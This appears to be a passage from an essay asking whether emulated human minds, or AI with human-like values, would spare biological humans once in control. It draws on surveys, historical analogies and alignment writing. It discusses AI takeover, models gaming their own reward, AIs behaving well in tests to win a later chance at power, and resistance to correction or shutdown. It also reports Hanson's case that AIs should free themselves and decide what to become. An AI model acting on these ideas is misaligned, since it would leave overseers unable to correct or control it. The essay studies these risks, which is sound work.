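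Emulations' political values could also lead them to care less about humanity. *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (2019) found that liberals care more than conservatives about friends relative to family, and about the world relative to the nation. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson describes subsistence farmers as having values closer to those of poor or conservative people today. If emulations on subsistence wages came to resemble those farmers, they might care more about their copy family and less about humanity. The argument takes several uncertain steps, though, and conservatives' weaker concern for the world relative to the nation doesn't imply that they want foreigners dead.

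The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey has asked nationally representative samples of Americans about AI since 2021 (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024). Respondents showed more moral concern for exact digital copies of human brains than for other kinds of AI, but their average concern for the copies was only 3.33 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Another survey asked 400 Americans how bad it would be to harm various beings, where 100 meant as bad as harming a typical human. Chimpanzees averaged about 84 and digital humans 44, even though the survey described digital humans as having the same capacity to suffer as biological ones. Participants rated that capacity at only 54 out of 100, so many apparently didn't believe the description. After four rounds of argument with an AI model, the rating for harming digital humans rose to 57, though some participants may have given the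 answer they thought the researchers wanted. The survey also recruited people through Prolific, an online platform. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) found substantial differences between attitudes on Prolific and those in a representative sample.

A biological human can wonder whether an emulation feels anything, but a faithful emulation would not have the same doubt about humans, because it remembers having a human body that hurt. In the survey, people's judgments of how bad it is to harm a being depended much more on its perceived capacity to suffer than on its intelligence. Emulations might therefore rate harm to slow, unintelligent humans as very serious. But the same people gave chimpanzees a score of 84, and chimpanzees are endangered, so we can't infer from how people rate harm to an animal whether they will leave it enough forest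 to live in.

The people who volunteer for scanning may not be typical either. A study of 1,007 people, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, found that those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and felt their lives mattered were least likely to approve of mind uploading. Early emulations might therefore include few people who consider biological life sacred, and more who think everyone would be better off as software.

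### Would emulations count humans as their own?

None of these cases involves rulers who could remember belonging to the group they ruled, as emulations could. The closest common parallel is probably how adults treat children. Every adult has been small, slow and dependent, and most societies now protect children by law, though they don't let them run the government. But adults also have children of their own to care about, while few emulations would ever have a biological child after being scanned.

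Liberia is a discouraging example of rule by people who had once been powerless themselves. Black Americans, many of them former slaves, began settling there in 1822. They and their descendants ruled the country until 1980, though they were never more than a few per cent of its population. They shared African ancestry with the indigenous majority and knew what slavery was. Yet they didn't give indigenous people citizenship until 1904, and in 1930 an international commission found that senior officials had been involved in shipping forced labourers abroad. The settlers didn't exterminate anyone, however, and their connection to the people they ruled was much weaker than an emulation's would be to biological humans, because most settlers had never lived as indigenous Africans.

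Emulations' ties to living friends and relatives would protect some humans more than others. If emulations came from 1,000 people, each with 150 close friends and relatives, they would know and love at most 150,000 living humans, or about one in 50,000. If they also cared about everyone close to those friends and relatives, the total would be at most 22.5 million, or about 0.3% of humanity.

Copying an emulation would multiply the number of people who love its biological relatives, but not the time those relatives have for them. If an emulated woman has a million copies, a million people remember her biological mother as their own. The mother would be extremely well protected at first. But if she talked on the phone for eight hours a day and gave each copy ten minutes, she would need 57 years to speak to all of them once. Nearly all the copies would know her only from recordings and from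 memories they shared with the other copies.

Speed could weaken sympathy too. One hypothesis is that compassion starts with simple cues, such as a face or the way something moves. To an emulation running 1,000 times as fast as a human, a smile that takes half a second to form would take more than eight minutes, and a crying child would look almost motionless. The emulation could watch a recording sped up to a natural pace, but it would have to wait nearly a week of subjective time for ten minutes of footage to be recorded.

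We can only guess how long emulations would feel kinship with humans. Among emigrants, the feeling often fades within a few generations, partly because the relatives at home die. But the mother of an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human would, if she lived another 20 calendar years, be alive for 20,000 of her daughter's subjective years. If strong attachment lasted for one subjective century, the attachment would be gone in just over five calendar weeks. Employers who kept starting copies from old saved states would renew it, and so would emulations who stayed at human speed, but neither would do so for the humans' benefit.

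### Which conditions went with survival

| Group | Legal standing | Lived apart | Cheap to spare | Help from outside | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirees | Strong, with votes | No | No | Rarely needed | Mostly kept their pensions |
| Uganda's Asians | Weak | Partly | Yes | Other countries took them in | Lost their property, but nearly all lived |
| Germany's Jews | Removed by law | No | Yes | Too little | More than half escaped; at least 160,000 murdered |
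| Native Californians | Almost none | Not once settlers came | No | None | Population fell by 80% |
| Isolated peoples in Brazil | Constitutional land rights | Yes | Yes | Foreign and domestic campaigners | Many survive, some groups destroyed |
| US horses and mules | None | No | No | None | Fell by 87%, then partly recovered |

No single condition was enough to protect a group. Legal rights protected people only while someone stronger was willing to enforce them. Separation helped Brazil's isolated peoples because few outsiders could reach them, but California's mountains stopped protecting the people there once gold was found in the rivers. Retirees have been supported despite the expense, while hated groups were harmed even when sparing them would have required little. The groups that fared best had powerful allies, such as voters who expected to grow old, foreign governments or the officials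 of a forest agency.

Biological humans would start with strong legal standing, because they would own nearly everything and have written the laws, but they couldn't defend it themselves under emulation control. They would live apart from emulations, but on land that emulations would want, and sparing all of it would require little sacrifice only once industry could move into space. Reaching that point would take about 13 months if energy use doubled monthly, or more than 1,000 subjective years for emulations. Most emulations would probably stop feeling like members of a human family long before then.

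The possible holders of control differ most in whether humans could get outside help. A single emulated ruler would face no pressure, so humans would depend entirely on her concern for them. Humans would be little better off under a copy family that agreed about everything. In a society of many families, some could take the humans' side and pay for their protection, as a few households in Maryland do for horses. Those families would have to be strong enough to keep the others off the land, and still care enough to do so after the first few calendar weeks.

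## How far the answer carries over to AI systems with human-like values

Suppose emulations controlled the world for a calendar decade and no biological humans were alive at the end. That would refute a developer's claim that an AI would be safe because it had human values. The developer could still say that the AI was better than human, but whether that helped would depend on why the emulations had failed. If they had killed people because they couldn't bear to wait a month, a patient AI wouldn't have the same problem. If they had acted out of spite, an AI incapable of spite might do better. But if the least caring emulations had made the most copies, AI systems could go wrong in the same way, because they can also multiply at different rates.

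Mineault and colleagues want AI designers to copy the brain's reliable perception and its ability to cooperate and work out what others are thinking, and to try to leave out its flaws. This takes much more understanding of the brain than emulation does.

Developers would learn less about AI if biological humans survived the decade than if they didn't. Emulations have human pasts as well as human values, and the pasts might be the reason the humans survived.

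### What an AI would have to share with emulations

An emulation's values are only one of several things that might stop it from harming biological humans, and today's language models mostly lack the others.

| What might hold an emulation back | Emulated person | Today's language model |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of being human | Decades of it | Has read other people's accounts |
| Ties to living people | Family and friends, at least at first | Conversations with a great many users |
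| Bodily empathy | Remembers pain, hunger and illness | Has no body to remember |
| Fear of punishment | Yes, unless it has sole control | Developers can retrain it or shut it down, unless it has control |
| Savings that depend on the law | Yes, in Hanson's forecast | Owns nothing |

None of these is clearly essential. People who have never gone hungry give money to famine relief, and an AI that had only read about hunger might care about it too. But developers couldn't prove an AI safe by showing that it answers moral questions as a decent person would. If emulations spared humans mainly out of love for their own parents, an AI with the same principles but no parents might not spare anyone.

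Language models already share some of the features that make emulations dangerous. Developers can copy a model onto thousands of machines, have it produce text much faster than a person can write, and restart it from a saved version. Models and emulations differ more in where their motives come from. An emulation gets its motives from a person's brain, while a language model gets them from training, in which it first learns to predict huge amounts of text, most of it by people, and then practises tasks while developers reinforce whatever earns a high score, or reward.

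The first stage gives the model detailed knowledge of human values, but a model can have that knowledge without holding the values, as a good con man does. The second stage affects what the model tries to do, and it reinforces whatever behavior scores well, regardless of why. The same thing happened to the negotiator in Shulman's kind of superorganism, who performed better after an alteration dulled her guilt.

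Training for reward might therefore leave a model caring more about its score than about the people it is supposed to serve. If an AI behaves well to get a high score, humans are safe only while they control the scoring, because an AI in control could give itself a perfect score.

### Does an AI need human motives to be safe?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give an AI a mix of drives that happened to earn reward, and that these will be much stranger than a desire to score well. They compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who had many children but produced people who like ice cream and use condoms. They think the world that best satisfied an AI's drives would be worthless to humans, and that a superintelligent AI could take over and build it.

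Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts that AI motives may turn out to be strange, though he is less sure of it. He was about to join the AI company Anthropic, and wrote that he was speaking only for himself. Evolution couldn't aim people directly at spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept. But language models learn what honesty and helpfulness are early in training, so those concepts can shape their motives. He also noted that when models misbehaved, it was mostly for reasons people could understand, such as finishing a task. He hadn't seen one decide to take over because its ideal world differed from ours.

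Carlsmith's main objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares assume an AI's values have to be exactly right. He accepts this for an AI that is going to rule, and his earlier essay "An Even Deeper Atheism" argues that the same worry may apply to a human ruler. Even an AI with perfect values would probably take over, because it could do more good that way. Carlsmith concludes that developers should build AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, rather than try to build a ruler.

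Carlsmith uses "human-like" to mean only that an AI's motives use human concepts. An AI that cared only about paperclips would count, as long as it meant the same thing by "paperclip" as people do. So he is asking whether a safe AI needs to share even our concepts, and he thinks it may not need to.

He compares such an AI to software that recognises cats. A doctored picture that wouldn't fool any human can fool the software, so it evidently doesn't recognise cats the way people do, but it still gets most new photos of cats right. Similarly, an AI might refuse to deceive people because of an odd notion close to honesty. If that notion and real honesty agree in every situation the AI meets, the difference does no harm. Two honest people would also disagree about a few bizarre cases.

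Carlsmith expects rules about actions to survive such differences better than goals do. Someone who refuses to lie checks whether each thing she might say is a lie. She isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, so she may tell the truth today even if that will lead her to tell five lies next week. By contrast, an AI pursuing a goal looks for the most extreme way to achieve it, and a slight mistake in the goal matters most at the extremes.

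He uses people as an example to show that an agent can resist correction without being murderous. People generally fight anyone who tries to kill or brainwash them, and their values differ, but they aren't trying to kill everyone. This is encouraging about human-like AI, but less so than it seems, because nobody has ever been able to kill everyone and get away with it.

Carlsmith lists four things that affect whether an AI will try to seize power: how content it is without power, how strongly it objects to the methods, how much it fears failing, and how much it wants what power would bring. Emulations already in control have no failed takeover to fear, so humans have to rely on the other three. An AI without control may behave well partly because a takeover could fail. Developers might therefore get good behavior from an AI that would fail the emulation test, as long as they never let it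 gain that much power.

Many of Yudkowsky and Soares's worries remain. An AI with a long and difficult task has reasons to get around its own rules, and if it won't lie, it may find a way to take over without lying. Strange motives also make it harder to predict what an AI will do when it first gets a real chance at power, and it might behave well in tests to get that chance. Carlsmith thinks such an AI could turn out to be safe, but says relying on this "seems extremely dangerous". He hopes early systems that mostly follow instructions will help researchers find a more controllable way to build later ones.

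A commenter on the essay doubted that current training could make AI refuse firmly enough for this. The commenter argued that people keep to their principles largely because of how they want to see themselves, whereas developers will mostly train AI to get results.

### Building in sympathy and pride

An AI might be able to have that kind of self-image. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, considers a hypothetical AI that learns the way the human brain does, but whose programmers decide what it finds rewarding. He starts from the argument that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AI probably can too, and if people can't, "we're screwed no matter what".

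Byrnes would build two human drives into an AI, sympathy and the desire for approval. Sympathy makes it pleasant to think of a friend being happy and unpleasant to think of a friend suffering. The desire for approval makes it pleasant when someone we like thinks well of us. People also have a reversed version of each drive for their enemies, which leads them to enjoy an enemy's suffering and to pick fights. Byrnes would leave the reversed versions out of the AI, which would be hard to do with an emulation.

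Sympathy alone would be dangerous, because an AI that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Byrnes relies on the desire for approval to prevent this. People who want others to respect them learn what others consider decent, and eventually take pride in behaving that way even when nobody is looking.

He isn't sure that pride would survive great power. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. If that is all that keeps him honest, it won't restrain an AI too clever to get caught. If a lie would gain someone $100 and getting caught would cost them $10,000, fear alone keeps them honest only while the chance of getting caught is above 1%.

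On the other side, Byrnes notices that he worries about getting caught even by people who wouldn't mind the lie. He also contradicts people openly when he knows they will think less of him for it. He seems to be protecting his self-image as an honest person more than his reputation. Other people try to live up to what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, even though a cartoon character can't find out what they do. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only under the right conditions.

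One condition is where the AI's pride comes from. A person might become a proud wine expert because their friends admire wine experts, or because they already loved wine. An AI that learned honesty to win admiration might discover that seeming honest works just as well. An AI that hated being confused might come to take pride in finding and sharing the truth, which Byrnes thinks is the more promising route. He would like to build a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" this way. It would work out how to protect the world from dangerous AI and advise people, leaving the decisions to them. Byrnes calls this his favourite plan, but he expects it to fail.

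The AI would also have to feel sympathy for the right beings. Byrnes thinks people instinctively recognise each other from cues such as faces, voices and ways of walking. An AI that got this wrong might care no more about humans than we care about bacteria, or might devote vast resources to the welfare of teddy bears. But programmers could tune its sympathy specifically to people. An emulation's sympathy would respond just as easily to other emulations, so a well-designed AI might stay more attached to biological humans than their own emulated relatives did.

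Programmers would also have to decide whether an AI's values could change. If they fix the values, the AI can't improve morally and may behave badly when the world changes unexpectedly. If they don't, nobody can predict what it will want in the distant future. Byrnes leans towards letting values change, since humanity already lives with that risk. But humanity has usually had generations to notice such changes, while an AI could go through them in weeks.

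Byrnes's opening argument is about what people can do, but people have always had to deal with others who could stop them. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of making the right decision, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will be right about 98% of the time. One of them ruling alone will be right 60% of the time, and so will 101 copies of her who think alike. Humanity might therefore be able to reach a good future even if it would be foolish to trust any one human to bring it about.

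Byrnes's argument leaves out the possibility that people can reach a good future only while they can restrain each other. If so, human-like AI might reach one too, but only if there were many AI systems with different views and similar amounts of power, and some of them sided with biological humans. Byrnes is mostly thinking of a single superintelligence that could run the world by itself. He says brain emulations would raise some of the same worries, particularly about unequal power.

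### What it would take to make an emulation obey

Carlsmith wants AI that will let people shut it down or change its values. Most people would never let anyone do that to them, so somebody would probably have to alter an emulated person before she accepted it. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company called OpenMind altering an emulation called Emma in this way. OpenMind starts from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so Emma isn't a copy of any one person, but she thinks much as people do.

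OpenMind repeatedly tricks Emma into believing she has escaped, to see whether she copies herself or kills her enemies. If she makes the wrong choice, the company erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. It makes her anxious or afraid whenever she has a forbidden thought, until she stops having it. Then it puts her through betrayal and bereavement to check that the changes last. After about 10 million subjective years of this, customers can start using her for some tasks. Her copies go through another 10 billion subjective years of testing before the general release, which includes special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

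Bradley and Saad describe ten ways in which this plausibly wrongs Emma. OpenMind destroys copies of her, makes her suffer, deceives and brainwashes her, watches her thoughts, and makes her work without fair pay, among other things. They don't think the obvious excuses are good enough:

- OpenMind might plead self-defence, but Emma is dangerous only because OpenMind made her.
- It might give her a wonderful life afterwards, but that does nothing for the copies it has already deleted.
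- It might ask for her consent, but she can't consent in advance to the process that makes her willing to consent. She also can't give informed consent to tests that work only if she doesn't know about them.

OpenMind could try to make Emma love her work so much that she didn't mind any of this. Bradley and Saad reply that OpenMind can't create her with those values from the start, so it would have to mistreat her to instil them. They conclude there is a strong moral presumption against creating and aligning beings like Emma. They don't recommend releasing her without safeguards, or claim that an ethical method is impossible.

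Testing a possible ruler in a simulated world that she seems to control would also require an elaborate deception. These moral problems would affect the safety of biological humans too. If OpenMind's methods worked, Emma would spare humans because the company had trained her to, so nobody could learn much from her about ordinary human morality. If the methods only seemed to work, OpenMind would have released an extremely capable person after millions of years of mistreatment.

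Bradley and Saad apply the same argument to the successors of today's language models, since developers already use or propose milder versions of many of OpenMind's methods. They think that even a 1% chance that an AI's interests matter as much as a person's would require a justification. The more human-like an AI is, the easier it is to tell what would hurt it, but the more likely it is that hurting it would be wrong. Making an AI less human-like doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because although such an AI might feel nothing, it might also suffer in ways that nobody could imagine.

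An AI with the sympathy and pride that Byrnes describes might therefore be harder to treat ethically than the odd but obedient kind that Carlsmith thinks could be safe. Bradley and Saad suggest a worldwide moratorium on more advanced systems, at least until there is a plan for both safety and fair treatment, but they admit this may be unrealistic.

### Are people just afraid of strange descendants?

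Hanson argues in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that we should free AI systems to decide for themselves what to become. He calls them our descendants rather than competing aliens. He says that fighting your descendants because they are strange is "a huge evolutionary mistake", in a passage that *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) quotes and criticises. On his view, fear of AI is partly fear of any future generation that is very different from one's own.

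Hanson also thinks that AI systems could free themselves without costing humans much. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he describes a mild revolution in which they take ownership of themselves and leave most other property alone. Because AIs can be copied, their wages would stay close to what they cost to run, as in his forecast for emulations. If an AI costs $100 a year to run and earns $105, its owner loses only $5 a year by letting it go. Humans who owned other property could still live well.

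Hanson has a point about values. Someone from 1700 would probably find much of modern life shocking, and few of us think that person should have had the power to prevent it. Anyone who wants today's values to last forever should worry about their own great-grandchildren as well as AI. Carlsmith partly agrees and says that if the usual reasons for fearing slightly different values also apply to humans, we should worry more about humans too. But he points out that AI systems differ from people far more than people differ from each other.

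The evolutionary part of Hanson's argument is weaker. People who use condoms already ignore what natural selection favours, and few of them think that is a mistake. AIs and emulations also don't carry anyone's genes.

The charge of prejudice also doesn't fit the fear of being killed. A mother who is afraid that her violent son will kill her isn't prejudiced against the next generation. Great-grandchildren usually inherit the world after their great-grandparents have died of unrelated causes, but AI systems and emulations could take it from people who are still alive.

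Emulations would be the least strange of these descendants, since they would remember human childhoods and laugh at human jokes. Caplan still thinks their speed, numbers and weakening ties to humans would make them dangerous. Developers could make an AI just as familiar without removing any of those dangers.
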